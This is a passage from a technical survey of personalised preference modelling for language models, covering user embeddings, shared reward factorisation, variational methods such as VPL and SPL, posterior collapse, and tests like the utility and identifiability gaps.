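A lookup table makes that link easier to learn. The model also uses the token vectors for "user 417" when it reads prices, dates and other users' IDs. Everything it learns about this person must go into parameters that affect everyone, and users 417 and 418 start with almost the same input even if their tastes are unrelated. A lookup table gives each person a separate vector that only their own choices change. Developers can penalise that vector, copy it to another device or delete it without retraining the rest of the model.

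Using a lookup table and soft prompting are the same if developers add a new token to the vocabulary for each user and train its vector. That vector is a row in a lookup table, and placing it before the prompt is soft prompting with a single vector.

Both approaches take a lot of computation to score the same response for many users. The ID or embedding affects the whole calculation, so the language model has to process the text again for each user. A weighted sum of shared scores avoids this repetition.

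### Weights over shared reward functions

Three groups independently built preference models around the weighted sum of shared scores from the earlier formality example:

$$r(x,y,u) = w_u \cdot \phi(x,y)$$

The language model computes $\phi(x,y)$ once, and each additional user requires only a few multiplications. Training finds the scores that best explain the users' choices, so nobody has to name them in advance.

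*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) starts with an existing preference model that represents each response as 4,096 numbers. In its experiments, it leaves that model unchanged and learns a linear map from the representation to the shared scores, together with each user's weights. A user's weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. The loss averages over each user's comparisons before adding up the users, so a person with 20 comparisons has as much influence on the shared scores as a person with 2,000. *Reward Basis Decomposition* pools the comparisons instead, which gives the most active users the most influence.

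Learning the scores and weights together is difficult because the model multiplies one unknown by another. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, found that the results varied widely with the random starting values and that training could end with uninformative user vectors. Their method, PReF, instead estimates the starting values from users' choices. It arranges the choices in a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair of responses, then applies singular value decomposition, a standard way to approximate a large table with a few shared patterns. These patterns supply starting values for the scores and weights, which ordinary training then refines.

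This starting point is useful only if several people judge the same pairs. If every pair has just one judge, the rows of the table have no filled entries in common, and the decomposition finds a separate pattern for each user.

In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) train the whole language model along with each user's weights. They replace the model's single output with $d$ outputs, and the user weights can be positive or negative. They also tried learning features from pooled data, without information about who made each choice, and then fitting weights for each user. For their simulated users, this did no better than a population model. Training a model to predict average preferences does little to preserve features on which people disagree.

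A large $d$ can instead prevent users from benefiting from each other's data. With at least as many features as users, the model could give each user a private feature with a weight of 1, which would amount to a separate preference model for each person. Barreto and colleagues therefore recommend limiting the number of features or regularising them.

### Opposite tastes need negative weights or opposite scores

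Suppose a model has only one shared score, which is higher for longer responses. LoRe requires each user's weights to add up to 1, so the single weight must be 1 and all users get identical scores. Without that requirement, different positive weights would change how widely each user's scores are spread, but every user would still prefer the longer response. A negative weight, such as −1, is needed to represent a user who prefers shorter responses.

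*Reward Basis Decomposition* tested this with 60 simulated users with planted preferences. Users disagreed about which response was better in 37% of the pairs. With one shared score, LoRe predicted 51% of held-out choices correctly, about the same as guessing, while signed weights reached 89%. LoRe also reached 89% with two shared scores. It can learn one score for length and another for brevity, and a mixture of the two can favour either.

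The disadvantage of non-negative weights shrinks as the number of scores grows. Signed weights on $K$ independent scores can represent a preference in any direction in a $K$-dimensional space, and non-negative weights can do so with one more score, if the $K+1$ scores are well chosen. In two dimensions, three scores whose directions are 120 degrees apart are enough, because non-negative combinations of them can point in any direction. Training still has to find scores that are spread out in this way.

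Signed weights carry a risk that noise will turn a user's weight negative, which reverses every prediction for that user if there is only one score. When *Reward Basis Decomposition* used a single score to model real choices by 200 users, the total weight was negative in 13 of 1,000 fits (one per user in each of five training runs). With non-negative weights, the model cannot represent a user's preference for factual errors unless one of the shared scores rewards such errors.

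### Why a single coordinate has no fixed meaning

It is tempting to read a user's first weight as "how much this person likes formality". But the same predictions are compatible with many different sets of weights. Write $e$ for the language model's representation of a response and $V$ for the matrix that turns it into shared scores, so that a user's score is $e^\top V w_u$. For any invertible matrix $R$,

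$$(VR)(R^{-1}w_u) = V w_u$$

Replacing $V$ with $VR$ and every $w_u$ with $R^{-1}w_u$ therefore changes all the weights and none of the predictions.

In the earlier example, a formal answer scored 0.9 on formality and 0.2 on conciseness, and a user with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 gave it a total of 0.76. If we replace the two shared scores with their sum, 1.1, and their difference, 0.7, the user's weights become 0.5 and 0.3, and the total is still $0.5 \times 1.1 + 0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.76$. The user with the opposite weights, 0.2 and 0.8, now has 0.5 and −0.3. The two users' first weights were very different and are now equal, although neither user's preferences have changed.

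Similarity between users can change too. The cosine similarity of the original weight vectors is 0.47. Dividing the conciseness score by ten and multiplying everyone's weight on it by ten raises the similarity to 0.94, again without changing any prediction. Clusters of users in a plot may therefore reflect an arbitrary choice of scale.

Shenfeld and colleagues penalise large user vectors partly because of this ambiguity, which allowed very large values in the scores or the weights without the penalty. The penalty discourages stretching the vectors but doesn't prevent rotating them all together, since rotation leaves their lengths unchanged. LoRe's constraints rule out most transformations because the new weights must also be non-negative and add up to 1. Some transformations may still be possible if no user has a weight close to 0 or 1.

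The combined vector $V w_u$ is the same under every such transformation, so researchers can compare it across users. *Reward Basis Decomposition* reports only these combined directions. To get interpretable axes, it computes how each user's direction differs from the shared one, then finds the main patterns in those differences.

### Ideal points and prototypes

With a weight on length, a user can prefer longer or shorter responses but can't prefer a medium length, unless training also happens to produce a score that peaks in the middle. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, build this possibility into the model. In one version of PAL, each user has an ideal point $a_u$ in the same space as the responses, and a response scores higher the closer it is to that point:

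$$r(x,y,u) = -\lVert f(x,y) - f(a_u) \rVert^2$$

All users share the function $f$, which determines which responses count as similar. If length were the only dimension and a user's ideal were 200 words, responses of 100 and 300 words would score equally, and both would score lower than a 200-word response.

Expanding the square for a single dimension $z$ shows how this relates to a weighted sum:

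$$-(z-a_u)^2 = -z^2 + 2a_u z - a_u^2$$

The last term is the same for every response, so it cancels in a comparison. This leaves a shared score, $-z^2$, plus $z$ times a personal weight, $2a_u$. An ideal point is therefore equivalent to a personal weight plus a penalty on extremes that is the same for everyone. In PAL's other version, the ideal point depends on the prompt, so someone can want brief answers about cooking and long ones about history. Bose and colleagues show that this version is a special case of their weighted sum.

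PAL learns $K$ prototypes and represents each user's ideal point as a mixture of them, with non-negative weights that add up to 1, rather than learning a free point for each user. Training starts with random weights, prototypes and shared functions. For each comparison, it mixes the prototypes into the user's ideal, checks which response fits that ideal better, and adjusts all three to reduce the loss.

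PAL represents each user's ideal as a mixture of prototypes, so that ideal can't lie outside the range of the prototypes. With prototypes at 100 and 400 words, PAL can represent a user whose ideal is 250 words but not one whose ideal is 600. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the model will not generalise to new users outside the prototypes' range, and suggest adding prototypes over time.

### Sharing information through a graph

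In an ordinary lookup table, a user who has made eight comparisons has a row based only on those eight. *CoPL* (Choi, Cho and colleagues, 2025) uses other people's choices to improve that row. It builds a graph with a node for each user and each response. A positive link joins a user to a response they preferred, and a negative link joins them to one they rejected.

All nodes start with random vectors. Each round updates a user's vector with information from the responses linked to it, using different learned matrices for positive and negative links. Response vectors are updated in the same way. After two rounds, a user's vector also depends on other people who judged the same responses. After four, it also depends on people who share responses with those people. The score is the product of the final user and response vectors, and training minimises the Bradley–Terry loss plus a penalty.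 Because each final vector depends on its neighbours' vectors, a single choice can produce gradients for many users' starting vectors, not just the vector of the user who made it.

These vectors can score only responses in the graph. To score new text, Choi and colleagues train a language model with several small sets of adjustable parameters, called LoRA experts. One expert is active for every user. The user's embedding selects a second expert and determines how strongly it affects the calculation, but isn't part of the input text. Two users with the same selection can get different scores only through differences in that strength, which limits how finely the model can tell people apart.

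The graph also needs overlap, meaning that different users must judge some of the same pairs. In one simulation, 10,000 users each judged eight of 25,993 pairs, so each pair had about three judges on average. If everyone judged only responses to their own prompts, the graph would split into a disconnected part for each user, and no information could pass between users.

### How many raters, and how different?

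All these designs depend on a shared part that works for more than a few people. Barreto and colleagues derive a bound on how far the average loss in a sample can be from the average loss in the whole population. Suppose $m$ raters each make $n$ comparisons. For a fixed model and many raters, the main term of the bound is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{m}\left(\frac{W}{n} + B\right)}$$

Here $W$ is the variance of the loss across one rater's comparisons, $B$ is the variance of the average loss across raters, and $\delta$ is the probability that the bound fails. Adding raters reduces every part of the bound, while adding comparisons per rater reduces only the part that involves $W$.

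If $W$ and $B$ are equal, going from 100 raters with 10 comparisons each to 100 raters with 1,000 each lowers this term by less than 5%. Spreading the original 1,000 comparisons over 1,000 raters lowers it by 57%. The formula favours one comparison per person because it concerns only how well a sample represents the population. A single comparison gives very little information about a person's own weights, so a dataset for user embeddings needs many raters and enough comparisons from each to fit a row.

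Chen and colleagues prove related results for a simplified, linear version of PAL. Let $D$ be the size of the response representation, $K$ the number of prototypes, $N$ the number of users and $m$ the number of comparisons per user. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the extra error for known users is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{D^2 + KD + KN}{Nm}}$$

When $N$ is at least about $D^2$, this simplifies to $\sqrt{K/m}$. The number of comparisons needed per person then depends on the number of prototypes, not on the much larger size of the representation. For new users, the error from the shared part shrinks only as the number of training users grows, which agrees with Barreto and colleagues' conclusion that extra comparisons can't replace extra raters.

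The condition on $N$ is hard to meet. A representation with 4,096 numbers gives a $D^2$ of nearly 17 million, while PRISM has about 1,500 participants. The theorem gives a sufficient number of users, so training may succeed with far fewer, but the theorem doesn't guarantee success for datasets as small as PRISM.

Adding raters also helps less if they are all alike. Suppose every rater gives formality twice as much weight as humour. Their choices depend only on that weighted combination, so the model could not learn to score the two separately, even from a million such raters. It therefore could not represent a later user who likes formality and dislikes humour.

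Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, formalizes this idea as a condition that the users' weight vectors must cover every direction in the space of rewards that could change which response is best for someone. Weight vectors that span the whole space meet this condition, but spanning it takes at least as many users as there are shared scores. Kang considers a system that keeps learning while it serves users, and measures how much worse its top-ranked responses are than the best available. The total shortfall stays below a fixed limit however long the system runs if the condition holds, but otherwise grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of interactions.

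Kang's proofs assume that each user's best response beats all others by some minimum margin, which is doubtful when a language model can produce many nearly equivalent answers. Developers usually train user embeddings on a fixed dataset. Kang's theorem on fast learning in that setting relies on the margin assumption and other regularity assumptions, and does not list diversity as a separate condition. The theory therefore supports using varied raters more strongly for continual learning than for one-off training.

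How developers collect data can reduce the variety that the shared part of the model needs. Chen and colleagues note that existing datasets often come with strict rubrics and checks on annotators' performance, and that a small fraction of users makes a disproportionate share of the choices.

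## Inferring an embedding from a few past choices

A lookup table has no row for someone who joins after training, and using a generic row does little better than a population model. To improve on that, the system has to infer an embedding from the person's past choices, which may number fewer than ten.

### Fitting only the new user's weights

When the score is a weighted sum of shared scores, developers can freeze the shared scores and fit only the new user's weights. With eight shared scores, they find the eight weights that minimise the Bradley–Terry loss on the user's few choices. LoRe, PReF and PAL all handle new users this way.

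When a user has made only a few choices, fitting an embedding to them can give less accurate predictions than a population model. Lee and colleagues created 2,000 simulated users by mixing ten existing reward models in random proportions, and trained on half of them. In the setting where users differed most, PReF predicted 94.4% of held-out choices for known users, who had each supplied 45 choices, but only 81.1% for new users, who had each supplied nine. A population model scored 90.5% on the same new users. LoRe constrains the weights, which limits overfitting, and its accuracy was nearly the same for known users (89.4%) and new ones (88.6%), though it still did worse than the population model on new users.

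### Learning where to start

Fitting usually changes the weights in small steps, so after a few steps they are still close to their starting values. In *One Adapts to Any*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore train those starting values. Their method, Meta Reward Modeling, is a form of meta-learning in which training repeatedly simulates the arrival of a new user.

The method splits each known user's choices into a small support set and a larger query set. An inner loop starts from shared weights $w_0$ and takes one gradient step on the support set:

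$$w_u = w_0 - \alpha \nabla \mathcal{L}_u^{\text{support}}(w_0)$$

An outer loop then measures the loss of $w_u$ on the query set and adjusts both $w_0$ and the shared scores to reduce it. Training therefore optimizes $w_0$ to work best after a step of adaptation, and the result may differ from the $w_0$ that works best without adaptation.

Suppose half of all users have an ideal weight of 1 and the other half −1, and the loss is the squared distance from the ideal. Without adaptation, the best starting point is 0. Suppose one adaptation step then covers 50% of the distance to the ideal for the first group but only 10% for the second, whose choices reveal less about them. The best starting point moves to −0.53, closer to the users whom adaptation helps less.

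On PRISM, Meta Reward Modeling predicted 64.9% of new users' choices correctly, compared with 64.2% for a population model. Several other few-shot methods failed to beat the population model. When Cai and colleagues fitted each user's weights without meta-learning, accuracy dropped to 63.1%. Meta-learning also changes the shared scores, so the 0.7-point gain over the population model may not come entirely from the new users' own choices.

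In the outer loop, Cai and colleagues give extra weight to users with a high query loss, whom they call hard to learn. Some of these users may have unusual tastes, but others may be inconsistent. Accuracy for the worst-predicted 10% of new PRISM users was 37.9% with the extra weight and 37.2% without it. Luck alone could produce figures this low. If the model had a 64.9% chance of correctly predicting any choice by any user, and each user had nine test choices (about the number in Lee and colleagues' version of PRISM), accuracy for the worst-predicted 10% would average about 37%.

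### Variational Preference Learning

An encoder computes a new user's embedding from their past choices in one pass through the network, without fitting. In Lee and colleagues' tests, this step took less than a millisecond per user for two encoder-based methods, while gradient fitting took 83 to 114 milliseconds. Both approaches also need time for a language model to process the past choices.

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) introduced an influential design of this kind, VPL, in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*. A language model first converts each response in the user's past choices, together with its prompt, into a vector. A small network combines the vectors of the chosen and rejected responses in each pair, and an attention layer merges the pairs into a summary of the user.

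The encoder doesn't output a single embedding. It outputs a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution over possible embeddings, with a mean $\mu_u$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_u$ for each dimension. VPL then draws an embedding at random:

$$z = \mu_u + \sigma_u \odot \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is random noise and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. All the randomness is in $\varepsilon$, so training can still adjust $\mu_u$ and $\sigma_u$ by gradient descent. If a user's past choices are ones that almost everybody would make, they give little information about that user, and a well-trained encoder outputs a large $\sigma_u$. The embedding then varies a lot from draw to draw, which makes the rest of the model less likely to depend on its exact value.

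The decoder is the part that produces the score. It takes the vector for a new response, joined to $z$, and outputs $r(x,y,z)$. Training the encoder and decoder together minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c,z) - r(x,y_r,z)\big) + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid \mathcal{C}_u)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

where $\mathcal{C}_u$ stands for the user's past choices and $q$ is the encoder's distribution. The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss on a choice by the same user. Its gradient reaches the encoder through $z$, so it rewards embeddings that help to predict what this user chooses.

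The second term is a penalty, with strength $\beta$, for moving away from a prior $p(z)$, which is the same for everyone. If the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the KL divergence for one dimension is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2\big)$$

The penalty is zero when the encoder's output equals the prior, and 0.82 when $\mu = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.5$. It grows as an embedding's mean moves further from zero or its spread becomes narrower. Without the penalty, the encoder could map each set of past choices to a distant point with almost no spread, and the decoder could memorise a separate answer for each point. The penalty makes users' distributions overlap, so a new user's embedding is more likely to fall in a region the decoder was trained on.

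With $\beta = 1$, the loss is an upper bound on the negative log of the observed choice's probability, where that probability is averaged over the prior on embeddings. Computing the average directly would take too much computation. Researchers often use a much smaller $\beta$, and Poddar and colleagues set it to zero in their largest language experiments, which removes the penalty.

Those experiments used simulated users based on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 scored responses for helpfulness, honesty, instruction following and truthfulness. Each simulated user prefers whichever response scores higher on one particular attribute. The UF-P-2 dataset has two types of user, and UF-P-4 has four. For UF-P-2, Poddar and colleagues kept only pairs on which the two types disagree, which limits a population model to about 50% accuracy. VPL reached 75% with GPT-2 as the language model. On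 UF-P-4, it reached 61.5%, against 53.5% for the population model.

They also checked that the gain came from the past choices. When they reversed a random quarter of these choices, VPL still beat the population model. When they reversed half, which leaves no information about the user, its advantage disappeared.

The encoder's uncertainty can also help determine which comparisons to show a new user. In simulated robot tasks, Poddar and colleagues chose the comparisons expected to give the most information about $z$, and needed half as many as with random selection to reach the same performance.

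### Why the model may ignore the embedding

Statisticians call the encoder's distribution the posterior because it describes which embeddings are likely given the user's choices. In posterior collapse, this distribution becomes the same for every user and the decoder's output stops depending on the embedding. The model is then a population model that makes the same predictions for every user.

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that VPL is prone to this failure and suggested two causes. One is that choices are noisy and several long texts are hard to compress into a vector, so the embedding is unreliable during training and the decoder learns to ignore it. The other is that the decoder receives the full prompt and response, so it can remove much of the loss by learning what people in general prefer.

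Collapse then sustains itself, because the prediction loss sends no gradient to the encoder when the score doesn't depend on $z$. Only the KL penalty still acts on the encoder, pushing $\mu_u$ towards 0 and $\sigma_u$ towards 1. The embedding becomes pure noise, so using it would help the decoder even less.

A strong penalty can cause this collapse, but weakening the penalty doesn't reliably prevent it. Kim and Kim trained VPL on UF-P-2 with the 3-billion-parameter language model Llama-3.2-3B, and it collapsed completely at $\beta = 3 \times 10^{-7}$ but not with a penalty ten times as strong. This supports their view that noisy choices and a powerful decoder contribute to the collapse.

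### Two ways to detect collapse

One of Kim and Kim's diagnostics is to reverse all of a user's past choices, to simulate a person with the opposite preferences, and run the encoder again. They tried this on Pets, a simple dataset with two types of simulated user who disagree only about whether dogs or cats are better. In a model that had learned to tell the types apart, the mean changed sign ($\mu_{\text{swap}} \approx -\mu$) and the variance stayed the same, as expected, since the reversed choices are just as informative but point the other way. In a collapsed model, neither the mean nor the variance changed.

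The other diagnostic counts active units, the dimensions in which the encoder's mean varies noticeably from user to user:

$$\mathrm{AU} = \#\{\,d : \mathrm{Var}_u(\mu_{u,d}) > 0.005\,\}$$

Kim and Kim report this as a percentage of the embedding's 1,024 dimensions. If the percentage is zero, the encoder gives practically the same mean for everyone. A high percentage is harder to interpret. The encoder receives the full text of the past choices, so its output could vary with the topics a user was asked about rather than with what the user likes.

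### Swap-guided Preference Learning

Kim and Kim's remedy, Swap-guided Preference Learning (SPL), turns the swap test into part of the training. It adds a guidance loss,

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + \cos(\mu, \mu_{\text{swap}})\big) + \tfrac{\eta}{2}\big(1 - \cos(\ell, \ell_{\text{swap}})\big)$$

where $\ell$ is the vector of log-variances and $\eta$ sets the balance between the two parts. The loss is smallest when reversing the choices reverses the mean and leaves the log-variances pointing the same way. An encoder that gives the same nonzero mean in both cases incurs the maximum loss on the first part.

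SPL also reshapes the Gaussian into a more flexible distribution through a series of shifts and rescalings, which depend on an extra encoder output, $c$. SPL computes $c$ for the original and the reversed choices, then uses half the difference, $(c - c_{\text{swap}})/2$, to control the shifts and half the sum to control the rescaling. Anything in $c$ that doesn't depend on which response the user chose, such as the topic, cancels out of the difference.

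The last change is in the decoder. VPL joins $z$ to the response's vector, whereas SPL uses $z$ to rescale and shift every number in that vector.

The table shows Kim and Kim's results with Llama-3.2-3B.

| Method | UF-P-2 accuracy | UF-P-2 active units | UF-P-4 accuracy | UF-P-4 active units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population model | 62.3% | – | 57.1% | – |
| VPL | 62.4% | 88% | 57.0% | 0% |
| SPL | 63.3% | 93% | 61.6% | 82% |

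On UF-P-4, VPL collapsed at all three penalty strengths that Kim and Kim tried and did no better than the population model. SPL was 4.5 points more accurate.

An embedding can have many active units, and so vary a great deal between users, without helping to predict their choices. On UF-P-2, VPL had 88% of its units active but only matched the population model. Similarly, on UF-P-4, SPL without its guidance loss had 79% of its units active but an accuracy of only 58.5%.

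VPL's 62.4% on UF-P-2 is far below the 75% that Poddar and colleagues reported, but the two versions of the dataset seem to differ. Kim and Kim's version probably includes many pairs on which the two user types agree, because a population model could not reach 62% if the types disagreed on every pair.

These simulated users are also much simpler than people. GPT-4's scores determine their choices, and the encoder only has to recognise which of two or four types a user belongs to. Even so, when Kim and Kim gave SPL only two to four choices per user, rather than the usual up to eight, its accuracy on UF-P-4 fell to 58.1%, about one point above the population model.

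### Borrowing from other users when evidence is thin

When a model has only two or three of a person's past choices, its best guess about that person is usually close to what other people prefer. Lee and colleagues build this into variational reward factorisation (VRF), which treats every user as a mixture of tastes learned from the whole population.

VRF's encoder outputs a separate Gaussian for each past choice and combines them, giving more weight to the more precise ones:

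$$\mu_u = \frac{\sum_i \mu_i/\sigma_i^2}{\sum_i 1/\sigma_i^2}, \qquad \sigma_u^2 = \frac{1}{\sum_i 1/\sigma_i^2}$$

If one choice gives a mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and another gives −1 with a standard deviation of 1, the combined mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.45. Each added choice makes the estimate more precise, even when the choices conflict, as they do here. The combined standard deviation can therefore be too small for someone with mixed tastes, unless the encoder assigns wide distributions to that person's individual choices.

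Each shared score has its own Gaussian in the same space. The closer a user's distribution is to that Gaussian, the more weight the model gives that score for that user, and the weights add up to 1. The KL penalty pulls users' distributions towards the mixture of these Gaussians rather than towards zero, so it moves the estimate for a new user with little data towards tastes common among known users.

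VRF also makes less confident predictions when the shared scores disagree. If $m$ is the weighted average of the score differences between two responses and $v$ is their weighted variance, the predicted probability is

$$P = \sigma\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1 + \pi v/8}}\right)$$

Suppose a user gives equal weight to two shared scores. One favours the first response by 3 points, and the other favours the second by 1. The average difference is 1, which would normally mean a 73% probability that the user prefers the first response. The variance is 4, which reduces the probability to 65%.

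On PRISM, VRF predicted 61.6% of new users' choices, compared with 60.2% for a population model and 58.8% for VPL. But when Lee and colleagues replaced the variance-adjusted loss with the ordinary one, VRF's accuracy fell to 58.1%. Dividing by a positive number never changes which response the model predicts, so the adjusted loss must improve accuracy through its effect on training. It could do so by improving the shared scores, and VRF's lead over the population model would then be weak evidence that it captures individual preferences.

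### Checking whether the population helps

Information about other people can also mislead. In *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026) designed CODuel, a method that keeps checking whether such information helps. They tested it on a simulated tutoring chatbot that can answer in six styles, such as proofs or worked examples. A language model plays the students, who arrive one after another and ask 24 questions each. For every question, the chatbot shows answers in two styles and the student picks one.

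A student's embedding has one number for each of six styles and a seventh for how closely the student's choices follow a rating model's ratings of how well each style suits the question. CODuel models the embeddings of earlier students as a mixture of Gaussians and uses this as the initial estimate for the next student, updating it after each choice. After $n$ students, it reserves at least $20/(20+n)$ of the initial probability for a broad distribution centred on zero, in case the new student is unlike the others. That minimum is 50% after 20 students and about 6% after 300.

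Alongside this, CODuel runs a learner that uses only the current student's choices. Both learners predict each choice before the student makes it. After every session, an "evidence gate" compares their predictions for all the students so far. The population-based learner picks the answers only if at least eight students have finished and its average advantage in log-probability is more than half a standard error. Otherwise, CODuel uses the individual learner.

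Puech and colleagues measure regret, how far the two displayed answers fall short of the best one available. They subtract the regret that no system could avoid, since every system must show two different styles. On new students and topics, CODuel had 23% to 26% less regret than the individual learner. The advantage grew from about 15% over the first quarter of students to almost 30% over the last, as the system learned more about the population.

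To test the gate, they shuffled the style labels separately for each student, so one student's preference for proofs might become a preference for worked examples, while another's might become something else. Each student's preferences stayed consistent, but earlier students' preferences no longer helped predict the next student's. They also simulated a population with random embeddings that shared no pattern. In both cases, CODuel's regret stayed within 1% of the individual learner's. Removing the gate raised regret by 13% in the random population but made no measurable difference for the shuffled students, so only the random population provides evidence that the gate prevents harm.

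To benefit from past users' data, a method needs to learn how much their preferences varied as well as their average. Two competing methods that start from the average preferences of past students did worse than the individual learner on one of the three test sets. In CODuel, a single Gaussian worked as well as a mixture during development, but replacing it with one tight cluster raised regret by 9% to 30% on the test sets. The spread determines how far the estimate should move after each choice. One choice in favour of a proof should change the estimate for a new student a lot if past students differed widely in how much they liked proofs, but hardly at all if they were all alike.

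## Testing whether the user embedding carries useful information

Training produces an embedding for every user, whether or not it helps predict that user's preferences. To test whether it helps, researchers remove the embedding, replace it, or refit it on different data, and measure what changes. The results can seem to conflict, because a model can depend heavily on having the right user's embedding and still predict choices no better than a population model.

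### Why distinct vectors and clusters are weak evidence

Users with different embeddings do not necessarily have different tastes. The rows of a lookup table usually start as random numbers, and two random vectors with 32 entries already point in very different directions, with a cosine similarity typically within about 0.18 of zero, where 1 would mean the same direction. Training on a few noisy choices adds further differences, even between people with identical tastes.

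Embeddings may also differ between users without affecting the scorer's output. Variational Preference Learning, for example, sometimes did no better than a population model even when most of its units were active.

Similarity scores are no more reliable, because rescaling the dimensions can change them without changing any prediction. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (2024) makes this criticism of matrix factorisation, and *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) replies that the ambiguity disappears if training fixes every vector's length at 1. Even then, the angle between two users' vectors doesn't show that the difference between them improves predictions.

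Plotting the embeddings also introduces distortions. t-SNE, a popular tool for plotting high-dimensional vectors in two dimensions, is designed to keep near neighbours together. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, proved that any t-SNE plot with clear clusters could also have come from data with almost no separation between them. Adding the same large amount to every squared distance between points makes them nearly equidistant but leaves the plot unchanged.

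Many clustering algorithms will find two groups in any data if they are set to find two. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) divided 21 annotators into two groups by their embeddings and trained a preference model for each group. The group models predicted 53.2% and 52.7% of held-out choices, compared with 52.1% for one model shared by all annotators. These gains are small, and the 52.1% is an average over all annotators, so a group model could have scored higher just because its group was easier to predict.

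### The utility gap

A more direct test is to train a second model without the per-user part and compare the two on the same held-out choices. The utility gap is

$$U = A_{\text{own}} - A_{\text{pop}}$$

where $A_{\text{own}}$ is the accuracy with each user's own embedding and $A_{\text{pop}}$ is the accuracy of the best comparable model without the per-user part.

A personalised model often has extra layers to process the user embedding, and those layers could improve predictions for everybody. A fair population model therefore keeps the layers but gives all users the same embedding. It also needs the same training data and equally careful tuning. If the models are compared on rating error, the population model should include an offset for each rater. Otherwise, the personalised model could have lower error just because it learned how lenient each rater is.

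A test that takes less compute keeps the personalised model and replaces each user's embedding with the average embedding when making predictions. This shows how much the trained model depends on individual embeddings, but it can exaggerate their value. Suppose half the users have an embedding of 1 and the other half −1. The average is 0, which the model was never trained on, so its predictions could be poor for everyone.

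The problem is less serious in designs that learn a shared value during training. P-RLHF trains a generic embedding on everyone's choices, and *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* sets each user's personal deviation to zero, which leaves the weights learned for the whole population.

*Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues, 2026) measured how misleading it can be to skip the retraining. Its model sorts news articles into 15 categories, using eight vectors that summarise six articles from a user's history. It predicts categories rather than preferences, but the same tests apply. With the user's own history, the model classified 79.4% of articles correctly. Hiding the history at test time lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points. But a model trained without any history reached 77.1%, so the histories added only 2.3 points. The rest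 of the drop came from removing an input the first model had learned to rely on.

A positive utility gap shows that the personalised model predicts better, but not that it has learned individual taste. The gain might come from extra parameters or from other information about the user. A gap of zero is also ambiguous, because people may differ in taste in ways the model can't learn from its data.

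### The identifiability gap

Another test gives the trained model a different user's embedding. The identifiability gap is the accuracy this costs:

$$I = A_{\text{own}} - A_{\text{other}}$$

A positive gap shows that the scorer uses the embedding and that the right user's embedding works better than the wrong one. This rules out complete posterior collapse, in which every embedding would give the same predictions. It doesn't show that using the right embedding is better than using none.

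Subtracting one gap from the other makes this clear:

$$I - U = A_{\text{pop}} - A_{\text{other}}$$

Giving a model the wrong user's embedding removes the benefit of the right one, and it can also make predictions worse than a population model's. In Romanova and colleagues' experiment, using a random user's history lowered performance by 10.1 points, of which 7.9 were harm from the wrong history and only 2.3 were the lost benefit of the right one (the figures don't add up exactly because of rounding).

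Suppose a population model and a personalised model both predict 70% of choices correctly, but the personalised model's accuracy falls to 62% when each user's embedding is swapped for another user's. The identifiability gap is 8 points and the utility gap is zero. The drop looks like strong evidence of personalisation, even though the personalised model is no more accurate than the population model.

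Swapping embeddings between users can lower accuracy even if their tastes don't differ. For example, one user might ask only about programming and another only about cooking, though they would agree on every pair of answers. The personalised model learns to judge the first user's answers by whether the code works and the second user's by whether the steps are clear. A population model can learn to apply the same standards by reading the prompt, so the two models are equally accurate when the personalised model has the right embedding. After a swap, the personalised model judges programming answers by whether the steps are clear. The embedding contains information about the user, but the prompt already provides it.

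The same numbers could arise when people's tastes do differ. Suppose that knowing a user's taste raises accuracy by four points, but the embedding is based on so few choices that its errors lower it by four points. With the user's own embedding, accuracy is 70 + 4 − 4 = 70%. Another user's embedding has the same errors and also reflects the wrong taste, which lowers accuracy by four more points, to 70 − 4 − 4 = 62%. In this case, more choices per person should make the utility gap positive, whereas in the programming and cooking case they would not.

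Swaps can also create combinations of inputs that were not in the training data. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, give the example of testing the importance of pregnancy in a model that also uses gender. Shuffling pregnancy status between people makes the model predict outcomes for pregnant men. In their simulations, two inputs had a correlation of 0.9, and shuffling one input at a time made random forests and neural networks appear to depend more on these two than on other inputs with the same true effect.

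Pairing a user embedding with someone else's prompts can create a similarly unnatural input. One remedy is to swap embeddings only between similar users, such as those who ask about the same topics. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) reports that restricting swaps made such tests much better at identifying the inputs that mattered. Hooker and Mentch's other remedy is to train a new model without the information being tested, which is also how to measure the utility gap.

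### Relabelling users before training tests nothing

Shuffling the user IDs among users before training does not show whether the embeddings matter. Suppose a researcher relabels user 417's choices as 982, user 982's choices as 35, and so on, and uses the new labels in both training and testing. All of user 417's choices still share one label that nobody else has, so row 982 of the lookup table learns what row 417 would have learned. Apart from random variation in training, accuracy stays the same however much or little the embeddings matter.

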